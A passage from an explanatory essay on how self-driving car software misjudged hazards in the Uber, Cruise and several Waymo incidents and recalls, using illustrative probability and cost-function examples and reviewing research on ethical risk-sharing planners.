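After the crash, Uber revised the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed, and altered how it combined information from different sensors. The car could now also use its maximum permitted braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking became available while Uber's software was driving. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but just over two seconds would have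 been enough even with the old braking limits.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian beneath the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard and moved to the right but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m), according to Autoblog (2023).

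Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the car chose this response. Part of the software, the Collision Detection Subsystem, detected collisions and selected a response based on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was. This time, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over.

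Pulling over is sensible after many collisions. If another car scrapes the side of a driverless car, staying in the lane blocks traffic and exposes the passengers to a second crash. Moving to the kerb reduces both problems, provided nobody is in the way. But if the car has hit a pedestrian, she may be underneath it or against the bumper, where any movement can injure her further.

The car had braked and steered before it hit her, so it had presumably detected something in its path. The recall report doesn't say whether the software recognised her as a person, whether it lost track of her when the car hit her, or why it classified the impact as a side collision. According to the report, the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian lying on the ground in front of the car. The software may have stopped tracking her and then classified the collision mainly by the impact, but the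 report doesn't confirm this.

If the software had kept its earlier observations after the impact, it would have had a reason to stay put, because someone was in front of the car immediately before the collision and nothing showed that she had moved clear. The software needed both facts to decide whether to move, and even an accurate reading of which side of the car was hit could not provide them.

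Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a month would have one such collision every 10 to 100 months on average. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault before it hurt someone, which is why developers also look for hazards systematically. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to learn when the fault could recur.

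The recall covered 950 copies of the software. Cruise updated the Collision Detection Subsystem and said that a car with the new version would have remained stationary in the October crash. Cruise didn't describe what the new version measures or stores, so outsiders can't tell whether it handles other collisions in which a person disappears from view.

The recall covered only what the car does after a collision. NHTSA was also investigating how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians before any impact, and had identified two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

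### An officer hidden by passing traffic

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed recall 26E-087 with NHTSA over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. It filed another recall the same day over closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each recall appears to cover the company's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

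The recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a news article that summarises the filing, says the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

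Waymo's report to NHTSA of a crash in Austin, Texas, that month probably describes the same collision. The copy published as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* says the car stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic and proceeded after cross-traffic cleared. It lists the car's speed as 8 mph and records property damage but no reported injuries.

The officer had told the car to stay stopped, and that order still applied after a few vehicles had passed. At a junction without an officer, a car can reasonably move off when the crossing traffic clears. In this case, an obstruction kept the car from seeing the other vehicle, but the officer may have been able to see it or may have been about to wave it through. By disregarding the order, the software may have discarded its best evidence that another vehicle was coming.

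In Tempe, Uber's software needed a few positions from its tracking history to calculate a speed, and newer positions would soon have replaced them. But an order to stop has to remain in force even if the car receives no new information about it. The software needs to record who gave the order, which vehicles it applied to and what would end it, such as the officer waving the car on.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed a software update for the fault on 6 November. AutoSpies says the company began installing it in mid-September, about four months after the crash, a much longer wait than after the collisions with the towed pickup. Waymo's public statement says the recall will "strengthen" how its cars handle intersections with manual traffic control, but doesn't explain whether the cars now remember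 an officer's order or use some other method.

### When not seeing someone is evidence

The simplest way to handle a hidden officer is to assume he is still there and his order still applies. But if the software never drops an order, the car may wait at an empty intersection long after the police have left, so the software needs a way to tell whether an officer is hidden or gone.

Probability theory offers one. Suppose the software is 95% sure that the officer is still directing traffic, and that it detects an officer in plain view 98% of the time. If it has a clear view of where he was standing and detects nobody, Bayes' rule gives

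P(still there) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.28

He has probably left, though the software should check again before the car moves. If a lorry blocks the view, however, the software would detect nobody whether he was there or not:

P(still there) = (0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.95

The failed detection gives no evidence of whether the officer is there, so the probability stays the same. These numbers are invented, but they show that the software has to track whether its sensors could have detected the officer, as well as whether they did. If the system passes on only a list of detected objects, the planner receives the same list, with no officer on it, whether the sensors missed the officer or could not have detected one.

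The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian who disappears in front of a car's bumper. If the sensors don't cover the ground there, failing to detect her is no evidence that she has moved away. The probability that she is under the car should stay high until a sensor detects her elsewhere or a person checks.

Old information can also mislead. An officer may leave while a lorry hides him, so the software should gradually lower the probability that he is still there. In a crowd, it may attach one pedestrian's tracking history to another and predict a movement that neither is making. Deleting the history when an object's class changes might prevent some of these errors, although the NTSB doesn't give this as Uber's reason. In Tempe, the class changed so often that the software repeatedly lost the history it needed to predict the pedestrian's movement.

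### Why a new cost term would not have been enough

As in the stopped-van example, the software weights a penalty by the estimated probability of the event, and it bases that estimate on the information it still has. This limits how much it would help to add terms to the cost function in response to these crashes, such as a large penalty for hitting a pedestrian, moving with someone beneath the car or disobeying a police officer.

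In Tempe, the software predicted until 1.5 seconds before impact that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. If it put the probability of a collision at zero, a penalty for hitting her would have added nothing to the cost, however large the penalty was.

The Cruise crash can be put in the same form with invented numbers. Suppose that staying in the lane costs 5, because the car blocks traffic and another vehicle might hit it, and that pulling over costs

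1 + 10,000 × p

where p is the probability that someone is beneath the car. Pulling over is cheaper only if p is below 0.0004, so even a slight suspicion that someone is there would keep the car still. But if the software treats the collision as an ordinary side impact and sets p to zero, pulling over costs 1 and the car moves. Increasing the weight from 10,000 to 10 million makes no difference.

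A cost term that doesn't depend on the missing fact could have changed what the car did. A penalty for any movement after a collision would have kept the Cruise car stationary, but it would also leave cars in live traffic after minor scrapes. Uber could have penalised speed near any object whose classification kept changing. That might have slowed the car in time, at the risk of the unnecessary braking that Uber was trying to avoid. Neither term would have given the software the pedestrian's position or direction of travel.

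Other parts of the software could have prevented a new cost term from having an effect. Uber's emergency rule suppressed braking for a second regardless of the cost assigned to a collision. Cruise's recall report describes a subsystem that chose a response based on the type of collision, and doesn't mention any comparison of costs. If the planner never compared pulling over with staying stopped, changing its cost function would not have kept the car still.

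A penalty for disobeying an officer would have affected the Waymo car only while its software still treated the order as in force. A penalty for entering an intersection with a blocked view might have helped more, because the car could still have detected the large obstruction. It might have moved forward more slowly, with more time to stop for the other vehicle, but it would still have been moving even though the officer had told it to wait.

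## How much a collision should cost, from a telephone pole to a pedestrian

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden telephone pole. The software had detected the pole but apparently rated it as something the car didn't need to avoid.

*Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) describes a car that hit a pole in an alley at 8 mph on its way to pick up a passenger. Nobody was hurt. Poles lined both sides of the alley, level with the road instead of up on a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles.

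Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
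4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

A hard edge on the map would presumably have kept the car away from the pole regardless of the pole's damage score, much as PDM-Closed's drivable-area gate overrides its other terms. A bin next to the pole could have had the same effect by accident. Because something else usually kept the car clear, the wrong score could go unnoticed on many drives. In *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a safety blogger guesses that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and asks how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

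Waymo doesn't explain how its software calculates the damage score or how the planner uses it. If the software identified the pole as something softer, the planner was missing a relevant fact when it scored its options. If the software identified the pole correctly but rated the collision as minor, the fault was closer to a wrong weight. Waymo updated the software on all 672 affected vehicles by 3 June and added the missing type of road edge to its map.

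### Telling a plastic bag from a post

A car that avoided every object would brake hard for plastic bags, and the vehicle behind might run into it. The planner therefore needs an estimate of how bad it would be to hit each object.

Suppose an object is in the lane and another vehicle is close behind. Braking hard costs 3, driving over a bag costs 0.1 and hitting a post should cost 1000. These numbers are invented.

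| What the software believes | Cost it gives to hitting a post | Expected cost of driving on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly a bag | 1000 | 0.1 | Drive on |
| 98% bag, 2% post | 1000 | 20.1 | Brake |
| Certainly a post | 1000 | 1000 | Brake |
| Certainly a post | 1 | 1 | Drive on |

The car should brake whenever the chance that an object is a post is above about 0.3%. If the perception system sends the planner only the most likely class, the planner treats the object in the second row as a bag and drives on. In the last row, the software has identified the post correctly, so better sensors wouldn't help.

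Light objects can also do more damage than their weight suggests. In a December 2024 crash report published by Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo car in Los Angeles knocked a plastic crate into the next lane. A scooter's front tyre hit the crate and the rider fell. In another report on the site, debris lodged in a Waymo car's wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on. Neither report includes a damage score, but a score based only on the first impact would leave out the rider's fall and the fire.

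### Chains and gates

A year after the pole crash, Waymo issued another recall over stationary objects. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 13 May 2024, eight days before the pole crash, and later cited seven such collisions. Waymo told the agency about nine more, and none of the 16 caused an injury.

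Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them, and doesn't mention a damage score. A chain is thin enough for sensors to miss, but software could also detect one and treat it as harmless because it looks slight, even though being fixed at both ends makes it dangerous. The public record doesn't show which fault was more common.

This fix took much longer than the one for the pole. Waymo says it was already working on the problem when the investigation began, but it didn't release the last software update until 7 November 2024. That update reached every car by 26 December. Waymo says the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, which suggests some could still happen.

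### Estimating harm to a person

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that estimates the risk each trajectory poses to each road user:

risk = collision probability × harm

Harm runs from 0, for a collision that injures nobody, to 1. The researchers estimate it in two steps:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

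H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two road users, A and B, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Δv_A is roughly how much the collision changes A's velocity. The values of c₀, c₁ and c_area come from US crash data, and c_area depends on where the impact occurs. The researchers fitted one version for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, measuring harm as the probability of a serious injury.

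If a 2,000 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.6 m/s and the car's by about 0.4 m/s. The formula therefore assigns far more harm to the pedestrian than to the passengers.

Some researchers use energy as a simpler measure of severity. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) does this with a method fast enough for real-time planning. But energy alone can be a poor guide to injury. The collision absorbs about 3.8 kJ if the car and the pedestrian move together after the impact, but 100 kJ if the same car stops dead against a rigid post. A planner that minimised absorbed energy would therefore hit the pedestrian rather than the post. Designers can avoid this by making severity depend on who the car would hit as well as on speed, as *MC-Risk* (2026) does.

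Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out property damage, age and gender. They also decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Their harm score would be zero for an empty car hitting a pole, so the score alone couldn't have prevented the Phoenix crash, but their planner separately favors collision-free trajectories.

### Dividing risk between people

For each trajectory, the planner records the highest risk each person faces at any moment. It then sets aside trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. In one of the researchers' examples, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind. Among the remaining trajectories, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and progress. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, it ignores comfort and progress and picks the one with the lowest risk cost, whereas a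 simple hard constraint would leave it with no trajectory to choose.

The risk cost combines four terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Total risk | The sum of everyone's risk, divided by the number of road users |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Worst-off | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ (gamma) of at least 1 |
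| Responsibility | A discount on the risk of people who helped create the danger |

The discount can apply to someone who breaks a traffic rule, drives a heavy vehicle or had more opportunity to avoid the collision. Geisslinger and colleagues hope it will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars just because they know the cars will stop. They keep the discount below 100% so that everyone's risk always counts.

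Their printed formula divides the total-risk term by the number of road users, but not the discount. With three road users and a 50% discount, the formula as printed would lower the combined cost of these two terms when the responsible person's risk increased. They clearly didn't intend this, because they explain that the planner should never seek to increase that person's risk without a benefit.

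### When the terms disagree

In another example with invented numbers, a car is on a narrow road with a cyclist on its right and an oncoming car on its left. The planner has two trajectories to choose from.

| Trajectory | Risk to cyclist | Risk to oncoming driver | Risk to car's passenger | Total risk | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep right | 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 | 0 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
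| Keep left | 0 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A planner that minimises total risk keeps right. One that protects the worst-off person keeps left to avoid the cyclist, who would be hurt most in a collision. It would keep left even if the chance of hitting the cyclist were one in a million, because the worst-off term doesn't include probability. If "worst-off" meant the person at highest risk, the car would keep right, where the highest risk to any one person is 0.0008, compared with 0.001 on the left.

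Equal weights don't give the terms equal influence. If γ is 1, the worst-off term contributes 0.8 for keeping right and 0.1 for keeping left, a gap of 0.7. The gap on total risk and equality combined is only about 0.0005. A larger γ shrinks the worst-off term, and in this example the car keeps left if γ is below about 34 and right if it is above. The value of γ therefore determines whether the cyclist or the people in the two cars bear the risk here.

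### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios. One used their risk cost with equal weights, a "selfish" planner minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner ignored risk. The scenarios covered city streets, country roads and motorways in regions including the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers didn't test the responsibility term.

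Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Their planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other people to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. These two groups still faced higher risks than other road users because a crash would injure them more.

This comparison favours Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, because it measures the same estimated risk that the planner tries to reduce. The harm in simulated crashes is a more independent check, and the results there were weaker, with the ethical and selfish planners causing similar harm to road users outside the car as a whole. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The Technical University of Munich (2023), where they developed the planner, said it had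 validated the software only in simulation and planned to test it on the road.

### Risk from another driver's point of view

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that Geisslinger and colleagues consider risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. A self-driving car in another driver's blind spot may have exact predictions of both vehicles' paths that the driver lacks. Its planner can rate cutting in as safe while the other driver has good reason to think it dangerous.

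They also claim that the earlier planner doesn't account for differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This seems wrong, because the planner's harm formula uses both masses and scores each road user separately. Their point about what each driver knows is stronger.

Their own planner estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's plan. The researchers ran it in 683 scenarios in three modes, which minimised the car's own risk, the risk to others, and the average of the two. Minimising the average instead of only the car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

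Minimising only the risk to others worked worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the average did. In the balanced mode, the car still merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but waited for a larger one when they were less certain.

These are changes in estimated risk, not in injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of that uncertainty are still at an early stage. The simulated traffic again didn't react to the car.

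### Should an injury have a price?

Supporters of explicit harm estimates argue that every planner already divides risk between people. A car that passes close to a cyclist to leave more room for an oncoming vehicle puts more of the risk on the cyclist, even if nobody wrote a rule about cyclists. IEAI, the Munich institute behind the planner, makes this argument in *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*. In an earlier paper, Geisslinger and four colleagues argue that a self-driving car's software computes every option and has to choose one. It has no default path like the track in the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five.

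Publishing the penalties lets outsiders check them and object. The reward function in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) deducts 15 points when the car leaves the road, the same as for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The training method also limits a separate measure of risk, based on Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula, which could correct for these equal penalties. Waymo's damage score, by contrast, became public only because of a recall.

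Critics object that lowering total risk can mean increasing one person's risk to protect others, without that person's agreement. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite a published comment arguing that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly conflict. The cyclist example supports the second point. Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles because they accept that no single one is enough, but choosing the weights then means settling the moral disagreement.

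They also cite research in which most people preferred to minimise overall harm. Such results depend on how researchers ask the question, as Hölzer (2025) explains in an *Enter Technico* review of Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book on self-driving cars. According to the book, 81.6% of people in one survey preferred to save more lives even when they could choose to treat both groups equally. Hölzer checked the survey's supplementary material and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and 17.9% choosing to save more lives. Even the correct figure would be weak evidence about ordinary driving, where the car divides small risks instead of choosing who dies.

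### Are the estimates good enough?

The other main objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to use in deciding who bears a risk. Hölzer considers it unresolved how to weigh injuries of different severity and how much probabilities should matter morally. In the cyclist example, minimising total risk favours keeping right only while the chance of hitting the cyclist is below 0.0025. If the true chance is 0.003 but the software estimates 0.001, the car keeps right even though this no longer minimises total risk.

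The errors may also affect some people more than others. Hölzer notes that smaller people, such as children, are harder for sensors to detect. A child the car hasn't detected adds nothing to any of the four terms. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the risk model would carry over into the planner's decisions. They also acknowledge that their model includes only uncertainty about other road users' movements.

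Leaving harm out of the cost function doesn't remove the uncertainty about it. PDM-Closed's collision gate, for example, treats hitting a pedestrian the same as hitting a car, and a fast impact the same as a slow one. A rough harm estimate is better because it can reliably distinguish hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph from nudging a parked car, even if it can't settle a close choice between hitting a cyclist and hitting an oncoming driver.

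Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz and wrote the review as a doctoral student, concludes that until cars can manage these uncertainties, they should brake in an emergency instead of swerving. He points to UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking for everyone involved, doesn't cause another collision and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. The Tempe crash supports his caution, because Uber's software planned to steer around Elaine Herzberg on the side she was walking towards.

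Always braking can also be the wrong choice. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses estimated impact energy to assess emergency manoeuvres in two simulated scenarios where a more aggressive move can reduce the expected loss. Those scenarios were chosen to suit such moves, so they don't show how often swerving would help on real roads. Regulation 157 also requires the car to compare the risks of swerving and braking before swerving, so the car still needs some of the estimates that Hölzer distrusts.

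A rule for emergencies doesn't determine how much room a car should leave when overtaking a cyclist. Some designers rank their requirements instead of weighing them, but they still have to set a limit on acceptable risk. Geisslinger and colleagues want road users to agree on that limit and on the weights, and expect that different countries may choose different values.

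## Waymo's errors with school buses, flooded lanes and closed freeways

Waymo's software detected the telephone pole in Phoenix but apparently treated it as harmless to hit. In three recalls from 2025 and 2026, the company also describes cars that drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, at least sometimes after recognising what was in front of them.

Each of these errors could be a recognition failure, in which the software doesn't detect the relevant fact, or a priority failure, in which it detects the fact but gives something else priority. In a planner with a cost function, a priority failure would usually mean a wrong weight. But Waymo's recall reports don't show whether its planner's priorities come from explicit weights, ranked rules or training on data, so a cost function is only one possible way to model these errors.

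### Setting off again beside a school bus

School buses in the United States flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and drivers have to stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus that was letting students off, then drove around it. The car came from a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of the bus near the students, and went down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing media coverage (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably occurred before.

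Waymo gave its explanation on 10 December in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. While the car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

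This looks mainly like a priority failure. The cars were already stopped or stopping for the bus, so the software had evidently recognised a reason to wait. The software also seems to have misjudged the situation, because a bus loading children usually isn't waiting for anyone to move. But even if the car had been in the bus's way, it should have stayed stopped until the bus's lights went off.

The features had been in the software before without causing this behaviour. According to Waymo, it appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September. The first case Waymo knows of came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. (That is the date of the Atlanta incident, but Waymo doesn't say whether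 it was the same car.)

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions. Its engineers had found the cause in October while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

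### How a new forecast can expose a wrong weight

Waymo doesn't explain why its software, using the new predictions, calculated that the cars were in the way. A small example with invented numbers shows how new predictions can change a decision even when the weights stay the same.

Suppose the car's cost function sets the penalty for staying still at 20 times the probability that the car is blocking a bus. The penalty for moving is 1 next to a city bus and 10 next to a school bus with its stop arm out.

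| Encounter | Forecast | Probability that the car is blocking the bus | Cost of staying | Cost of moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City bus about to pull out | Old | 0.4 | 8 | 1 | Move |
| City bus about to pull out | New | 0.9 | 18 | 1 | Move |
| School bus loading children | Old | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | Stay |
| School bus loading children | New | 0.6 | 12 | 10 | Move |

The new forecast is better for city buses because it assigns a higher probability of pulling out to a bus that is about to do so. If the cars meet many more city buses than loading school buses, the new forecast could also be more accurate on average. An engineer comparing the two versions by average accuracy would then have a good reason to release the new one.

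The cost of 10 for passing a school bus was always too low. At that cost, the car drives past whenever the forecast probability that the car is in the way exceeds 50%. The old forecast never went that high next to a loading bus, so the car always waited, and tests of the old version would not have revealed the problem with the weights.

Going back to the old forecast would fix the error with school buses but lose the improvement for city buses. Raising the cost of passing a school bus above 20 would also work, because the probability of blocking it can't exceed 1. But if the cost of blocking a vehicle grew with every second of delay, the car could still pass a bus that took a long time to load. A rule that the car must stay put while the red lights flash wouldn't depend on the forecast, but without an exception it would also keep the car in the way of an ambulance. Waymo's description of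 its fix is consistent with either a higher cost or a rule.

Waymo's features for priority vehicles resemble the courtesy term that made Sun and colleagues' simulated car back up towards one vehicle to let another through. Waymo's software seems to have made a similar mistake by accommodating the bus at the expense of the children around it.

### Violations after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's violations with cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent to the company on 20 November, reported 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating for about four hours every morning and every afternoon until it could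 guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. The district took this as proof that the updates weren't working, but some cars didn't receive the fix until 17 November and may still have been running the old software. Waymo refused to suspend service around schools and said it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

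An incident on 12 January 2026 can't be explained in that way, because every affected car had the fix by then. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and both stop arms out on the other side of the road. The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

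A person failed to recognize that the school bus was active. The fix gave more weight to staying stopped for an active school bus, but that doesn't help if the software relies on a person who wrongly says the bus isn't active.

A planner doesn't have to accept such an answer completely. Suppose the software was 90% sure that the signals were active before it asked, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 2% of cases with active signals and rightly answer "No" in 98% of cases without them. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the signals are active after the agent answers "No":

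P(active) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.16

If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should keep waiting or ask someone else. This ratio is invented, and the NTSB doesn't report the software's confidence level. But the car stopped before it asked, so it had probably detected something about the bus.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Before it decided on the December recall, Waymo's safety board had considered how often human drivers do this. Human violations are a useful benchmark for overall risk, but they don't make it acceptable for a car to pass a bus it has already stopped for.

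NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. The agency also wants to identify what caused the incidents after the fix, Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which summarises the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential and that opening an inquiry isn't a finding that the fix failed.

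Without the total, it is hard to tell how much the fix helped. The fault had existed for about eight weeks when Waymo finished installing the fix, and NHTSA opened the inquiry almost 51 weeks later. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.6. School holidays and changes in how much the cars drove would also complicate the comparison.

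The later incidents could also have a different cause, as the one on 12 January did. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo for evidence that could show the cause, including video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the paths the software predicted for other road users, with a brief explanation of each decision. It also asked what role remote assistance played. The new forecasts might still be the cause if, for example, the software predicted that a bus was about to move, but a change in priorities wouldn't have prevented the violation if the software never detected the stop arm.

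### Slowing for floodwater but not stopping

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but drove on at a reduced speed. According to the report, the defect was that a car on faster roads might slow for such water but not stop.

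The software had therefore detected the water and slowed down in response. This suggests a priority failure, but Waymo's use of the word "potentially" means there may also have been a partial recognition failure. A car can see the water's surface more easily than its depth, so it may have detected the flood but underestimated the danger.

Waymo doesn't explain why the defect affected only faster roads. One possibility is that stopping there is more dangerous, because a vehicle behind might hit the car. To use invented numbers, suppose driving on at full speed costs 5 in shallow water and 400 in deep water, while slowing down costs 2 in shallow water and 200 in deep water. For simplicity, only the cost of stopping depends on the road. It is 3 on a slow street and 10 on a fast road, whatever the depth.

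| Probability that the water is deep | Keep speed | Slow down | Stop on a slow street | Stop on a fast road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12.9 | 6.0 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 44.5 | 21.8 | 3 | 10 |

The car stops on the slow street if its estimated probability is above 0.5%, but on the fast road only if it is above about 4%. At 2%, the car stops on the slow street and only slows down on the fast road. At 10%, it stops on both.

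In this model, the San Antonio car could have driven into the water because it underestimated the depth, gave too much weight to the danger of stopping, or gave too little weight to the danger of losing control in deep water. Any of these errors would make it slow down without stopping.

A planner that makes a new decision several times a second should also update the cost of stopping as the car slows. A car crawling along a fast road already faces much of the risk of being hit from behind, so stopping adds less risk than it would have at 40 mph. If the planner keeps using the original cost, it will stop less often than it should.

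Another possible explanation is that the car detected the water too late to stop comfortably. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 53 m to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². Waymo doesn't say how far away the car was when it detected the flood or how hard it braked. But Waymo says the car "proceeded at reduced speed", so it seems unlikely that the car was still trying to stop when it reached the water.

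On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. This first remedy didn't change how the software responds to a flooded road. Four days later, the company decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- or sixth-generation driving system. In its report of 6 May, Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

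Waymo can keep its cars away from floods only if it knows where the floods will be. Later in May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restrictions evidently hadn't kept every car away from water, although CBS News doesn't say whether these streets were fast enough to fall under the recall.

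### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven more cars drove into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers both groups, but Waymo gives a different explanation for each.

The Phoenix cars drove past signs marking the ramps as closed. Waymo says the cars didn't recognise the signs, so weighing the inputs differently wouldn't have helped. Road crews had planned the closures, so Waymo could also have learned about them from a source other than the cars' sensors. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identify closures.

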